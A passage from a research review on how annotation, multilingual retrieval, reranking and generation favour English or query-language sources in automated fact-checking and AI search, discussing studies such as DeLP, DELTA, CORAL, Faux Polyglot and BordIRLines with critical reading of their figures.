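The note writers are not a neutral standard either. Andreou and Sirivianos found that they tend to write notes matching their own position on both divisions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that contributors may underrepresent some regions and languages. As with AVeriTeC's scoring, low overlap may therefore mean the model found a better local source.

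### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to recruit annotators from the places the claims are about. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset about attitudes to gender, annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled 3,200 YouTube comments for each country. The researchers warn that such small panels cannot represent a whole country. Each panel also labelled only its own country's comments, so the dataset cannot show whether Kenyans and Nigerians would judge the same comment differently. Measuring such differences would require both panels to label some of the same comments.

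More raters would also help smaller languages on X. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, which suggests the main problem was a shortage of raters.

Resnick and colleagues paid $1 for each rating that required research, and found that about four such ratings predicted a journalist's judgement as well as another journalist could. At that price, hiring four annotators in each of five regions would cost about $91,000 for a dataset the size of AVeriTeC, before translation and quality checks. Singh and colleagues spent about $800 on GPT-5.5 to build CommunityFact, or five cents per claim, which explains why researchers are tempted to use models instead. For about $6,000, four annotators from each region could label a sample of 300 claims.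 This would show how much the verdicts depend on who gives them, though it would not correct the rest of the dataset.

Dataset makers can also publish every annotator's label instead of only the majority label, which takes little extra work because the labels already exist. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reviews studies in which models trained on the full spread of labels consistently did better than models trained on a single combined label. Publishing every label would also let AVeriTeC's makers keep the claims they discarded when annotators repeatedly disagreed. But views that no annotator holds will still be missing, and a split vote may reflect carelessness instead of a real dispute.

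Researchers need information about annotators' backgrounds to study how they affect evidence and verdicts, which raises privacy concerns. AVeriTeC had only 25 annotators, so a public table of their ages, genders and countries could identify some of them. Being identified might be more dangerous in Cameroon, where professional fact-checkers already avoid checking the government, than in Canada. European Union law also gives special protection to data about political opinions, religion and ethnic origin.

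Researchers can reduce the risk by recording broad regions instead of countries, making political questions optional, and publishing agreement between groups instead of individual records. Nationality is only a rough guide to what someone believes, and five annotators from a region may differ from another five for reasons unrelated to where they live. For most fact-checking datasets, the annotators' region and the languages they read would be most useful to record, because these affect which sources they can find and understand, and reveal much less about them than a political profile would.

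## How retrieval favours some languages and places

An automated system, like an annotator, can judge a claim only from the pages its search returns. Before the generator reads anything, the system writes a query, sometimes translates it, compares it with the pages in an index, ranks them, and keeps the top few. Each step can favour English or foreign pages, and later steps rarely recover a page that was dropped early.

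### Wording the query

Chat assistants search with short queries, but some fact-checking systems use longer ones. These systems have a language model write an imaginary fact-check of the claim, then search for pages that resemble it. The imaginary fact-check shares more vocabulary with real evidence than a one-line claim does, but the model fills in the details from its stored knowledge, so the query includes the model's assumptions.

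Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured this effect on 500 AVeriTeC claims. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, write supporting, refuting and balanced passages for each claim, then ran the same search with each type. Only 42% of all the documents retrieved with the supporting or refuting passages appeared in both sets of results. For the refuting and balanced passages, the figure was 56%.

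The model also refused to write supporting passages for 94 of the 500 claims, including one that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write refuting passages for only two. A system built on this model would therefore search more for evidence against sensitive claims than for evidence supporting them.

The verdicts changed much less than the evidence. Supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 points, and the other passages changed no verdict's share by more than 0.8 points. These are net changes, so shifts in opposite directions on different claims can cancel out. The searches drew on AVeriTeC's knowledge stores, which include the gold evidence, so wording may matter more on the open web.

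Bakke and Heggelund introduced the slant deliberately and did not test assumptions about countries, but such assumptions could enter a search in the same way. If a user in Accra asks what the Supreme Court decided and the model writes a passage about the US court, the search will return American pages even if the index contains many Ghanaian ones.

### Translating the query

English pivoting favours English pages most directly, because the system compares English text with English text. Translation can also lose names and phrases that identify the right page. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Korean question about the last time South Korea "had" the Olympics. Searching with the English translation returned a passage about the country's record as a participant, and the system answered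 1988. When the query also included the Korean wording and Korean page titles, the search returned a passage about the Games held there, and the system correctly answered 2018.

### Comparing and ranking pages

Without pivoting, a multilingual system relies on embeddings to match a question with pages in other languages. According to *SHIFT* (2026), the embeddings of two pages with the same meaning are often far apart if their languages differ, so pages in the query language take too many of the top places. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) tests for this by taking the top 20 results for each question, removing every correct document in any language, and counting the languages of the rest. None of the remaining pages answered the question, so relevance could not easily explain a surplus of pages in the query language.

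Embeddings can also favour pages in languages other than the user's. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports that even strong retrievers may rank a translation of a passage above the version in the user's language. Uneven training data is one likely reason. BGE-M3, the retriever in several of the studies below, was trained on text in 194 languages, but 43.9% of that text was English and 20.5% was Chinese.

Park and colleagues used BGE-M3 to search Wikipedia in 13 languages. They ran 2,827 questions in each language and recorded the languages of the top 50 passages. The table compares some of their results with each language's share of the collection's passages.

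| Query language | Its share of the collection | Its share of the top 50 | English share of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| Spanish | 7.6% | 17.4% | 29.5% |
| Korean | 1.2% | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| Arabic | 2.5% | 15.3% | 24.9% |
| Thai | 2.8% | 3.1% | 32.4% |

English was the most common language in the results for every query language. For Korean questions, Korean passages appeared about 14 times as often as their share of the collection would predict, and English passages only 1.2 times as often. English still led the Korean results, mainly because the collection contains so much of it. Thai passages got almost no such boost for Thai questions, which returned ten English passages for every Thai one.

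### Where the list is cut off

Many systems pass the top 50 passages to a reranker, a second model that compares each one more closely with the question and keeps perhaps five. In Park and colleagues' study, English and the query language together supplied 44% of the top 50 across all 13 query languages. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used the same retriever on nearly the same questions but looked at the final five. With a widely used reranker, English and the query language supplied either about 60% or just over 70% of them (the paper gives both figures). Reranking therefore seems to remove much of the variety the first search found.

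For the question "Who plays the blue lady in The Fifth Element?", the reranker put five passages in the query language first, though none of them named the actress. A passage in another language that named her ranked tenth, so the generator did not receive it and hallucinated an answer.

To estimate how much the reranker's choices lowered answer quality, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 candidates by language, had the generator answer from the best five in each language, and kept whichever answer scored highest. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100. This overstates what a better reranker could achieve, because the method makes several attempts and uses the correct answer to choose among them. Even English questions gained nine points. Still, the reranker's relevance scores had a correlation below 0.2 with answer quality, so it clearly has room to improve.

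### The rank-shift measure

These counts cannot show whether a retriever favours a language or simply finds better pages in it. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, tried to separate the two by changing a passage's language while keeping its meaning. They retrieved passages for a question, translated those in other languages into the query language, and ranked them again. If a passage rises after translation, its language had presumably been holding it back. The score for a question is

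score = 100 × Σ max(r − r′, 0) / Σ (r − 1)

where r is a translated passage's old rank and r′ its new one. The bottom of the fraction is the total rise if every passage reached first place. Suppose that three translated passages move from ranks 3, 5 and 9 to ranks 1, 4 and 10. They gain two places, one place and none, out of a possible 2 + 4 + 8, so the score is 21.

Park and Lee also translated passages into languages other than the question's. For Korean questions, passages scored 42.21 on average when translated into Korean and 44.36 when translated into English. English also scored higher than the question's language for French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese questions. They concluded that retrievers prefer both the question's language and high-resource languages, especially English.

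The measure counts rises in rank and ignores falls, so a random reshuffle of 50 translated passages would score 34 on average. Apart from those for English, most cross-language scores lie between 33 and 39, close to that level, so they are weak evidence of preference. The measure also depends on the translator, because a clumsy Korean translation may rank low for reasons unrelated to the retriever. When Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions with a better translator, the result for Korean questions reversed, with Korean scoring 47.15 and English 42.59. For French and Spanish questions, the results still favoured English.

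### The DeLP correction

In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues argue that the original scores reflect more than a retriever's language preference. A retriever may also return English pages because the collection has many of them, because only they contain the answer, or because the question concerns an English-speaking country. Their corrected measure, DeLP (debiased language preference), uses regression to estimate how much of each score such factors explain, and keeps the remainder.

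The three main factors are exposure, gold availability and topic locality. Exposure is a language's share of the top 50 results. Gold availability is the share of questions for which that language's Wikipedia has the page marked as containing the answer. Topic locality is the share of questions about places or cultures associated with the language, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The regression also includes the size of each Wikipedia, the length of its passages, and whether the query and the document share a language. If s is the original score for query language q and document language d, and φ the list of factors, then

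DeLP(q, d) = s(q, d) − φ(q, d) · β + μ

The weights β come from ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so handles overlapping factors better. Adding μ, the average original score, keeps the corrected scores on the original scale. The table shows the scores before and after correction, averaged over three embedding models.

| Query language | Own language, before | Own language, after | English, before | English, after |
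|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 42.21 | 43.38 | 44.36 | 37.69 |
| Japanese | 45.50 | 49.19 | 45.37 | 38.70 |
| Chinese | 45.81 | 50.60 | 45.35 | 38.68 |
| Portuguese | 39.76 | 46.08 | 47.23 | 40.55 |
| French | 43.74 | 40.05 | 47.84 | 41.16 |
| Italian | 41.72 | 39.05 | 47.30 | 40.63 |
| Spanish | 41.30 | 38.19 | 47.39 | 40.71 |

English falls below the language of the question when that language is Korean or Portuguese, and far below it when it is Japanese or Chinese. English still scores highest for French, Italian and Spanish questions. Park and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent preference for English reflects where the evidence is, and that retrievers mainly favour pages in the language of the question.

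The table supports this less firmly than it first appears to. English loses 6.7 points in every row, so whether it stays ahead depends largely on how the correction changes the other language's score. Portuguese gains 6.3 points and Spanish loses 3.1, although the two languages are closely related and started with similar scores. For Spanish questions, the corrected scores put Chinese (40.39) and Japanese (39.76) above Spanish. It is hard to believe that a retriever favours Chinese pages over Spanish ones for Spanish questions. For Korean questions, Japanese scores marginally higher than Korean.

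Park and colleagues check the correction in two ways. The correlation between the scores and exposure falls from above 0.99 to about 0.14 after correction, but this is weak confirmation because a regression removes such correlations by design. In the second, more informative check, they moved the correct answers step by step from Korean pages to English ones while keeping the retriever's preference fixed. A measure of pure preference should have barely changed. The original score varied by 10.35 points and DeLP by 9.56, so the correction removed less than a tenth of the unwanted variation.

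The direction of the finding is plausible, and the better translations in the earlier study also support it for Korean. But DeLP's exact values are too unstable to show how much preference contributes to each language's results.

### How much of the availability comes from annotation

The argument for DeLP rests on the finding that English Wikipedia holds gold evidence for 73.29% of the queries, while none of the other languages listed exceeds 1.4%. The way the queries are counted may exaggerate this gap. Park and colleagues count each of the 2,827 questions 13 times, once per query language, for a total of 36,751. Their main set-up pairs English Wikipedia with the edition in the user's language, which suggests that they credit the Korean edition only for questions asked in Korean. If so, its share could never exceed 7.7%, and its 306 queries, reported as 0.83%, would be 10.8% of the questions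 for which it could have been credited. The Japanese figure would be 18%. English would still be far ahead, but by much less.

The gold labels also come from English. The questions are from Natural Questions, an English dataset, and were later translated into other languages, while the labels point to pages in English Wikipedia. Park and colleagues then followed Wikipedia's links between editions to see whether each page had a counterpart elsewhere. This method misses any Korean article that answers the question under a different title, as well as any page without a working link, so the measured availability partly depends on where annotators looked.

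Park and colleagues acknowledge that a question can still be answered when its gold page is missing. The model Qwen3-235B scored 42.29 on Korean questions with retrieval and 27.54 without it, so the search did return useful material, though some of it was in English.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues measured which language's passages led to the best answer. The useful passages were spread over many languages, which suggests that the reranker discards good evidence and that availability cannot be the whole explanation. However, their method exaggerates the spread, because if passages in six languages all lead to the right answer, it gives each language equal credit, even if any one would have been enough.

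Neither experiment fully separates the effect of language preference from the effect of content, because Wikipedia's language editions differ in content. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to studies that rely on naturally retrieved evidence.

The cause makes no immediate difference to readers. A Thai user gets mostly foreign pages whether the retriever is biased towards them or Thai Wikipedia has too little content.

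### Finding earlier fact-checks

Before checking a claim, a system may search for an existing fact-check of it. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this task.

In the first, six open models judged whether fact-checked claims were relevant to social media posts, using 16,000 post-claim pairs in 20 languages. The researchers gave the instructions either in English or in the language of the material. When post and claim shared a language, giving the instructions in that language instead of English lowered the average score by only half a point, from 67.2 out of 100. With the briefest instructions, the loss was 4 points. Scores fell most in Burmese, with one model dropping from 73 to 30.

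English posts had no general advantage in this experiment. With English instructions, five of the six models did better on Arabic posts than on English ones. Most of the problem came from models following instructions less reliably in some languages.

In the second experiment, Vykopal and colleagues used embedding models to search a large collection for a fact-check matching each of 1,239 posts. The better model ranked a correct fact-check first for 38.8% of posts and included one in the top 20 for 88.5%. Its incorrect top results often had similarity scores as high as its correct ones.

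Some fact-checks were retrieved far too often. COVID-19 and vaccines made up 23.0% of the posts but 49.5% of the retrieved claims, while politics made up 22.4% of the posts but 8.7% of the claims. A stray fragment of website code reached the top 20 results for 159 posts. The researchers note that the collection's mix of topics may explain part of this. If so, the skew begins with what outlets chose to check. Either way, a fact-check of a rumour about a provincial election competes with many articles about vaccines.

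Language models can improve retrieval by judging which of the retrieved claims are relevant. With Qwen3 8B, the share of correct first results rose to 63.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, it was only 38.9%, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

### English pivoting and DELTA

English pivoting often raises scores, whatever its effect on the mix of sources. In Park and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-235B, it raised scores on Korean questions from 40.14 to 54.57 and on Thai questions from 40.73 to 60.46. Scores on Spanish and German questions fell by two or three points, perhaps because the model already handled them well. Some of the gain is circular, because the questions and gold pages were originally in English. The scoring, which counts matching three-character sequences, may also favour systems that answer in English, since Korean answers are only about half as long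 as English ones.

Park and colleagues built a remedy, DELTA, on their findings. It combines the original question, its English translation, page titles in both languages, alternative names and a short note on the region into one query. If a language model classifies the question as culture-specific with high confidence, DELTA repeats the local wording up to three times to give it more weight. On non-English questions with Qwen3-235B, DELTA averaged 62.7, compared with 58.8 for English pivoting, and took no longer to run. It worsened results on English questions because the repeated text added nothing new.

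DELTA's extra clues also help the generator. When Park and colleagues changed the question given to the generator but kept the retrieved passages the same, the average score rose from 63.1 to 72.9. Because the gold pages are mostly English, DELTA's success in finding them does not show that users see more local sources.

One of DELTA's failures shows how the choice of gold answer can reflect a national viewpoint. Asked in Korean who was president during the Korean War, DELTA added the name of Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president at the time, and gave him as its answer. This counted as wrong because the dataset's gold answers are Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower. The question doesn't specify a country. An American probably had the American presidents in mind, but a Korean user would find DELTA's answer sensible.

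### CORAL and the choice of collection

DELTA changes the query but leaves the collection fixed. Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, let a language model choose which Wikipedia editions to search. This "planner" might pick Sundanese and Indonesian for a question about West Java. A second role, the "critic", scores each passage from 0 to 5 for relevance, usefulness, specificity and fit with the cultural context. It combines the scores as

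total = relevance + ½ (usefulness + specificity + fit)

and discards any passage with a total below 6 or a single score below 2. If too little remains, the planner chooses other editions, rewrites the query and tries again.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One contains 1,345 questions in Korean about Korean culture. The other contains questions in English about everyday life in places whose languages have few online resources, so it tests whether a system can find evidence about a place when the language of the query doesn't indicate which place it is. The same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, generated all the answers.

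| Collection searched | Korean culture | Places with low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 55.7 |
| Local-language Wikipedia only | 53.5 | 51.9 |
| English Wikipedia only | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| All 13 languages | 50.8 | 56.5 |
| All 13 languages, with passages translated into English | 53.8 | 57.8 |
| CORAL's choice | 58.9 | 61.8 |

English-only retrieval outperformed local-only retrieval even on questions about Korean culture, where it led to 34 more correct answers. For the low-resource languages, searching only the local Wikipedia gave worse results than not searching. These editions are often small, and a weakly related passage can mislead the generator. A small generator may also process English better than Korean or Sundanese, which would explain why translating the passages helped. These results are fair evidence for English pivoting when the local collection is sparse,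 but multiple-choice questions cannot show whose account of an event a model would give in an open-ended answer.

CORAL did best on both sets. On the low-resource languages, it beat the strongest fixed method by 4.0 points according to the results table, or 3.58 according to the paper's summary. Most of the improvement on Korean questions came from choosing the editions, which raised the score from 50.8 to 57.4 before any query rewriting.

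CORAL had an advantage in this comparison because its planner and critic were Qwen3-235B, a model nearly 80 times the size of the generator, while the fixed methods had no such help in choosing sources. In a sample of 158 rewritten queries, 54% added details to narrow the search. Some of those details may have come from the larger model's stored knowledge, so assumptions in that knowledge could steer the results just as the imaginary fact-checks did. The critic's score for cultural fit also depends on what the model has learned about the culture, which may be weakest for the places where CORAL is most needed.

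A simpler option, which *SHIFT* mentions among existing remedies, is to translate the question into several languages, search in each, and merge the results. This takes more time per question, and someone still has to decide how many results to include from each language. If the system reranks the merged list and keeps only five passages, English and the query language may again fill most of the slots. Reserving one or two slots for the language of the country in question would prevent this, but could let in a poor page when the local collection has nothing useful.

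## How models weigh sources in different languages

After retrieval, the model generates an answer from a fixed set of documents. To study this step separately, researchers keep the documents' content the same and change only their language or the language of the question.

### Invented festivals and wars

Sharma and colleagues based their test on a festival on an invented planet and a war between two invented regions, subjects no model could have read about. They wrote ten core facts for each, then edited them to make a second version. The planet is full of "minions" in one version and "wonders" in the other, and each version of the war takes one side's view of who betrayed whom. GPT-4-turbo expanded the facts into news reports and stories, which the researchers ran through Google Translate. This produced 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic.

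The first test measured retrieval, using 43 questions in each language and eight embedding models. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question. If each language had the same number of documents, a search that ignored language would have returned about 20% in that language.

Retrievers differ widely in how strongly they favour passages in the query's language. *MLAIRE* tested 33 retrievers on passages with the same meaning in 12 languages. The widely used multilingual-e5-large scored the query-language version highest for 99.9% of questions, compared with 64.4% for BGE-M3 and 24.0% for the older LaBSE. Random choice would give 8.3%. Retrievers that were better at finding the right content tended to favour the query language less.

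To test generation, Sharma and colleagues gave each model both versions of a subject and asked the same questions. They paired every language for the first version with every language for the second, so document order could not explain a preference for a language. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and each model answered 5,375 times. To identify which version an answer drew on, the researchers compared it with answers the model had written from each version alone.

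The answers drew on the document in the query language 42% of the time, the foreign-language document 29.58%, both 8.55%, and neither 19.8%. The figure for both is probably too low, because a longer answer generally counted as using both only if its similarity to each of the two one-sided answers was above 0.7. A summary that gives each side half its length will not closely resemble either one-sided answer, and an answer that scored 0.69 for one side and 0.68 for the other would count as one-sided.

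Among answers that drew on only one document, 59% used the one in the query language, compared with the 50% expected from a model with no preference. The generator's preference for the query language seems much weaker than the retriever's, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

The preference also depended on what the question asked for.

| Question | Used the query-language document | Used the foreign document |
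|---|---|---|
| Festival: a general summary | 57.1% | 25.4% |
| Festival: a fact on which the versions disagree | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Festival: a choice between two contradictory facts | 28.7% | 27.6% |
| Festival: a fact that only one version contains | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| War: a neutral question | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| War: a question that favours one side | 43.5% | 36.3% |

When only one document contained the fact, the models found it almost as often in a foreign-language document as in one in the query language, so they could evidently read both. But when asked for a summary, they used the query-language document more than twice as often as the foreign one. Users can therefore get the foreign account if they know to ask about it, but a Hindi speaker who only asks what happened at a festival may never learn that Arabic reports differ.

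When neither document was in the query language, the models used English documents 49.3% of the time, German 44.5%, Chinese 42.1%, Hindi 40.8% and Arabic 39.8%. Sharma and colleagues point out that this order follows the amount of text available in each language. English is clearly ahead, but the figures for Chinese, Hindi and Arabic are too close to rank with confidence.

Invented topics keep the model's stored knowledge out of the experiment. They also avoid the safety rules that models apply to real controversies, which may be stricter in English than in Hindi. Because either side of the war can appear in any language, the test measures the effect of language alone.

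In real disputes, language and viewpoint usually go together, and the model often has an answer before it reads any sources. Faux Polyglot cannot show how models weigh sources under these conditions. It also does not cover people who share a language but not a point of view, such as Peruvians and Spaniards. The models it tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

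### The same document in another language

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested six open models, some from 2025, on longer answers with citations. They took 270 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, each with several relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short report on each question, citing the numbered documents. After automated checks, the researchers kept 792 sentences, each with one well-supported citation.

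They then showed a model the question, the documents and one of these sentences, and recorded whether it cited the right document number. They translated only the correct document and left the others in English. The effect of language ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = accuracy with the document in ℓ − accuracy with the document in English

The table gives the accuracy of three of the models, in per cent.

| Language of the correct document | Qwen-3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
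|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.6 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Chinese | 49.2 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Arabic | 47.6 | 78.4 | 67.3 |
| Bengali | 41.3 | 77.9 | 68.8 |
| Swahili | 30.4 | 74.0 | 67.3 |

All six models cited English documents most accurately. On average, accuracy was 8.1 points lower for Spanish documents and 23.9 points lower for Swahili ones. The drop was largest when the correct document was in the middle of the list, where models tend to overlook material anyway.

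Lower accuracy could mean that a model prefers English or that it reads Swahili badly. A second experiment by Ki and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations. When they translated all the documents into Swahili, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.3%, still below the 85.9% it had reached in English. Although they interpret the remaining gap as further evidence of a preference for English, there was no English document to prefer, so the gap more likely reflects difficulty in matching an English sentence to Swahili text. If so, competition from English documents explains only about half of the original loss in accuracy. For Qwen-3 8B with French documents, it explains about 2 of the 14 points lost.

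The design also gives English an advantage, since o3 wrote the sentences from the English documents and probably reused some of their wording.

### When the English document is irrelevant

In another experiment, Ki and colleagues gave the models one relevant document and one irrelevant one, usually on a related topic, as in a real search. When asked how long the Omo River in Ethiopia is, the model cited an English passage describing where the river begins instead of a Korean passage giving its length as 760 km.

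Given one relevant and one irrelevant document, both in English, Gemma 3 27B cited the relevant one 94.4% of the time. This fell to 86.2% when the relevant document was in Spanish. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 97.4% to 92.6%. Accuracy dropped in 41 of the 48 combinations of six models and eight languages. In most combinations, models still chose the relevant document about nine times out of ten, though the paper says they "frequently" cite irrelevant English ones. A reader who follows a wrong citation will not find the answer there and may wrongly conclude that the model made it up.

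For questions in other languages, the pattern reversed. The models generally did worst when the relevant document was in English and the irrelevant one was in the language of the question.

### Questions in other languages

Ki and colleagues also repeated their main experiment with the questions and reports in each of the eight languages. They tested four arrangements, separately varying whether the correct document and the other documents were in English or the query language. In 28 of the 48 model-language combinations, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the query language and the rest were in English. In another 7, it was highest when every document was in the query language.

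In the remaining 13 pairs of model and question language, the model did best when the correct document was in English. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for six of these pairs. Five of the six models did best with English documents on Chinese questions, although Chinese is a high-resource language. The general preference for the query language therefore has large exceptions, and a developer would need to test each model and language separately.

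Giving a model evidence in the user's language may also improve its answer. *MLAIRE* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, received each question with the correct passage in either English or the query language. When the question was not in English, the English passage lowered accuracy substantially, and the model answered in the wrong language more often. These two effects overlap because the scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer in English to a Thai question would presumably count as wrong. Still, a retriever that ranks passages in the query language higher may sometimes improve the model's answers, even if it also narrows the range of viewpoints.

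### Who owns the territory?

Unlike with invented topics, models already have answers about territorial disputes, and documents in different languages often take different sides. For BordIRLines, Li and colleagues took questions from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) and varied the languages of the Wikipedia paragraphs they supplied with each one. In one arrangement, they avoided paragraphs in the language of the question, for example by supplying Arabic paragraphs with a Spanish question about Ceuta, a Spanish city that Morocco claims.

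The table shows the geopolitical bias of four models, in per cent. A positive number means the model names the controlling country more often when asked in that country's language than in the other claimants' languages.

| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B | Command-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 21.3 | 25.4 | 31.2 |
| Query language | 12.4 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 12.9 |
| Query language and English | 4.2 | 6.4 | 16.4 | 6.3 |
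| English only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| All relevant languages | 2.4 | 3.6 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| A language other than the query's | 4.7 | −4.5 | −9.0 | −0.8 |

In the last row, the bias reverses for three of the four models. They name the controlling country more often when the question is in another claimant's language, because the documents come from a different side. GPT-4o's bias shrinks but does not reverse. The documents can therefore outweigh both the language of the question and the model's stored knowledge, at least in smaller models.

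No single set of languages works best for every model. GPT-4o and Command-R had their lowest positive bias when given documents in all the relevant languages, but Llama 3 8B did better with English documents alone. The bias of Command-R 7B, a smaller version of Command-R, rose from 3.5% without documents to 45.8% with documents in the query language.

Models also differ in how easily retrieved documents change their answers. China and North Korea have disputed islands in the Yalu River, which runs along their border. Most of the paragraphs retrieved for questions about these islands were irrelevant, and the relevant ones were neutral. GPT-4o answered "China" with or without the documents. GPT-4o-mini answered "China" without them but switched to "North Korea" for all the English questions when it had them. None of the relevant paragraphs favoured North Korea, so better evidence for its claim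 cannot explain the switch.

The Arabic and Spanish articles on Ceuta have different authors and content, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of a document's language from the effect of what it says. Faux Polyglot can separate the two, but it leaves out the real viewpoints that these articles contain.

One possible remedy is to have the model compare the opposing documents before it answers. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested this on the same kind of territorial questions and reports gains of 15% and 19.6% in GPT-4o's consistency over ordinary RAG. But the measure rewards the model for naming the country in control, so a model that always did this would get a perfect score even if it never mentioned the other claim.

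### Do models prefer the user's language or English?

Some of these results suggest that models prefer sources in the language of the question, and others suggest that they prefer sources in English. Much of the disagreement comes from the language of the questions that researchers asked. When a question is in English, both preferences favor English sources. The best-known result in *Linguistic Nepotism* comes from English questions, so it cannot show which preference is responsible.

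For questions in languages other than English, the studies are fairly consistent. Models usually favour a relevant document in the query language if one is available, as both Sharma and colleagues and Ki and colleagues found. If there is none, they tend to favour English documents, as in Faux Polyglot.

The mix of retrieved documents also affects which languages a model cites. Even a generator with no language preference will cite English pages most if the retriever supplies mostly English pages. The retriever may do so because more of the evidence is in English, which the DeLP correction tries to account for. When Li and colleagues searched in all the relevant languages for English questions, 93.9% of the documents GPT-4o received and 94.8% of those it cited were in English, so the model added almost nothing to the existing skew.

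GPT-4o's citations for other languages also show that the rule is only approximate. For Korean questions, 54.7% of the documents but 28.5% of the citations were in Korean. For questions in traditional Chinese, 34.1% of the documents and 44.9% of the citations were in the query language. Results varied most for languages with few resources. Some received all of the citations for questions asked in them, and others received none.

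Users who ask in English may therefore be the least likely to see sources in other languages. A Kenyan who asks in Swahili may get a mixture of Swahili and English pages, because the preference for the language of the question conflicts with the preference for English. If she asks the same question in English, both preferences favour English pages, even over a better Swahili report.

### Which source to believe

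Documents can also conflict because one publisher is less reliable than another. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for evidence on 3,180 claims from AVeriTeC and another fact-checking dataset. For 611 of them, GPT-4 found that some of the top ten pages supported the claim and others refuted it. One of these was the false claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism. Mehr News, an Iranian agency, repeated the claim, while the BBC contradicted it.

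The simplest way to settle such a conflict is to have the model answer from each passage separately and take a majority vote. In the tests by Ge and colleagues, the majority answer was right about 80% of the time with each of three open models, but always answering "no" would have been right 79.5% of the time, because "no" was the correct answer for 486 of the 611 claims. On a score that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" claims, majority voting got only 46 out of 100. Voting also counts every copy of a story as a separate vote.

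Ge and colleagues then added information about each publisher, mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. This information helped most when the model could read a description of the publisher beside each passage, but the best such method beat the best method without descriptions by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Using ratings to rank the passages often lowered the score, by about three points for Llama 3.1 and Mistral compared with answering directly from the passages. This was partly because a reliable publisher may have nothing useful on the claim.

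Ratings can also favour well-known and English-language publishers. Ge and colleagues ranked passages by

score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the claim concerns a hospital strike in a Moroccan province. A local Arabic newspaper has a relevance of 0.9 but no rating, while an international agency has a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 0.9. If the system treats the missing rating as zero, the newspaper scores 0.90 and the agency 1.05. If it uses a neutral value of 0.5 instead, the newspaper scores 1.15 and comes first. The only thing that changed is how the system treats an outlet that nobody has rated.

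A rating site is more likely to have assessed outlets that its staff and readers know. Ge and colleagues had a language model write a profile of each unrated publisher from Google searches, but these profiles brought no clear improvement. An outlet that few other sites have written about will probably get a thin profile, however good its reporting is.

People make a similar mistake. The annotators who checked the conflicting pages rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check considered unreliable. They may have been judging how familiar or professional a source looked.

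Reputation is still useful evidence, as the Pogba claim shows, but it becomes a proxy for fame when a system cannot distinguish an outlet with a record of errors from one with no record at all. A single rating per outlet also hides how its reliability varies by subject. Mehr News was wrong about a French footballer, but it may well be right about the date of a council meeting in Tehran, and there may be no English-language report of that meeting.

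## Which countries' sources AI search tools cite

Companies disclose little about how their AI search tools find and weigh pages, but the tools usually list their sources, so outsiders can sort them by country. Researchers did this in three 2026 audits of news in Latin America, health questions in twelve countries, and humanitarian crises in Africa. In most of the countries they studied, foreign and international publishers supplied most of the sources. That share depends heavily on the language of the question and on what the researchers counted as local.

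### News about Latin America

The largest audit, by Kerche and colleagues, covers Latin America and was published in November 2026. They sent questions about 1,901 events to four language models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, xAI's Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. They also searched Google, Bing and Yahoo. The events concerned Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti.

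The researchers made 49,207 requests, simulating four types of user. A "local" searched from the country in its own language, and a "tourist" searched from there in English. The other two searched from the United States, a "diaspora" user in the local language and a "foreigner" in English.

They again measured diversity by the effective number of outlets, which falls as responses share more of the same ones. They also calculated the domestic source share, the average fraction of outlets that come from the country the question is about:

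D = average of (domestic outlets in Sᵢ) / |Sᵢ|

where Sᵢ is the set of outlets in response *i*.

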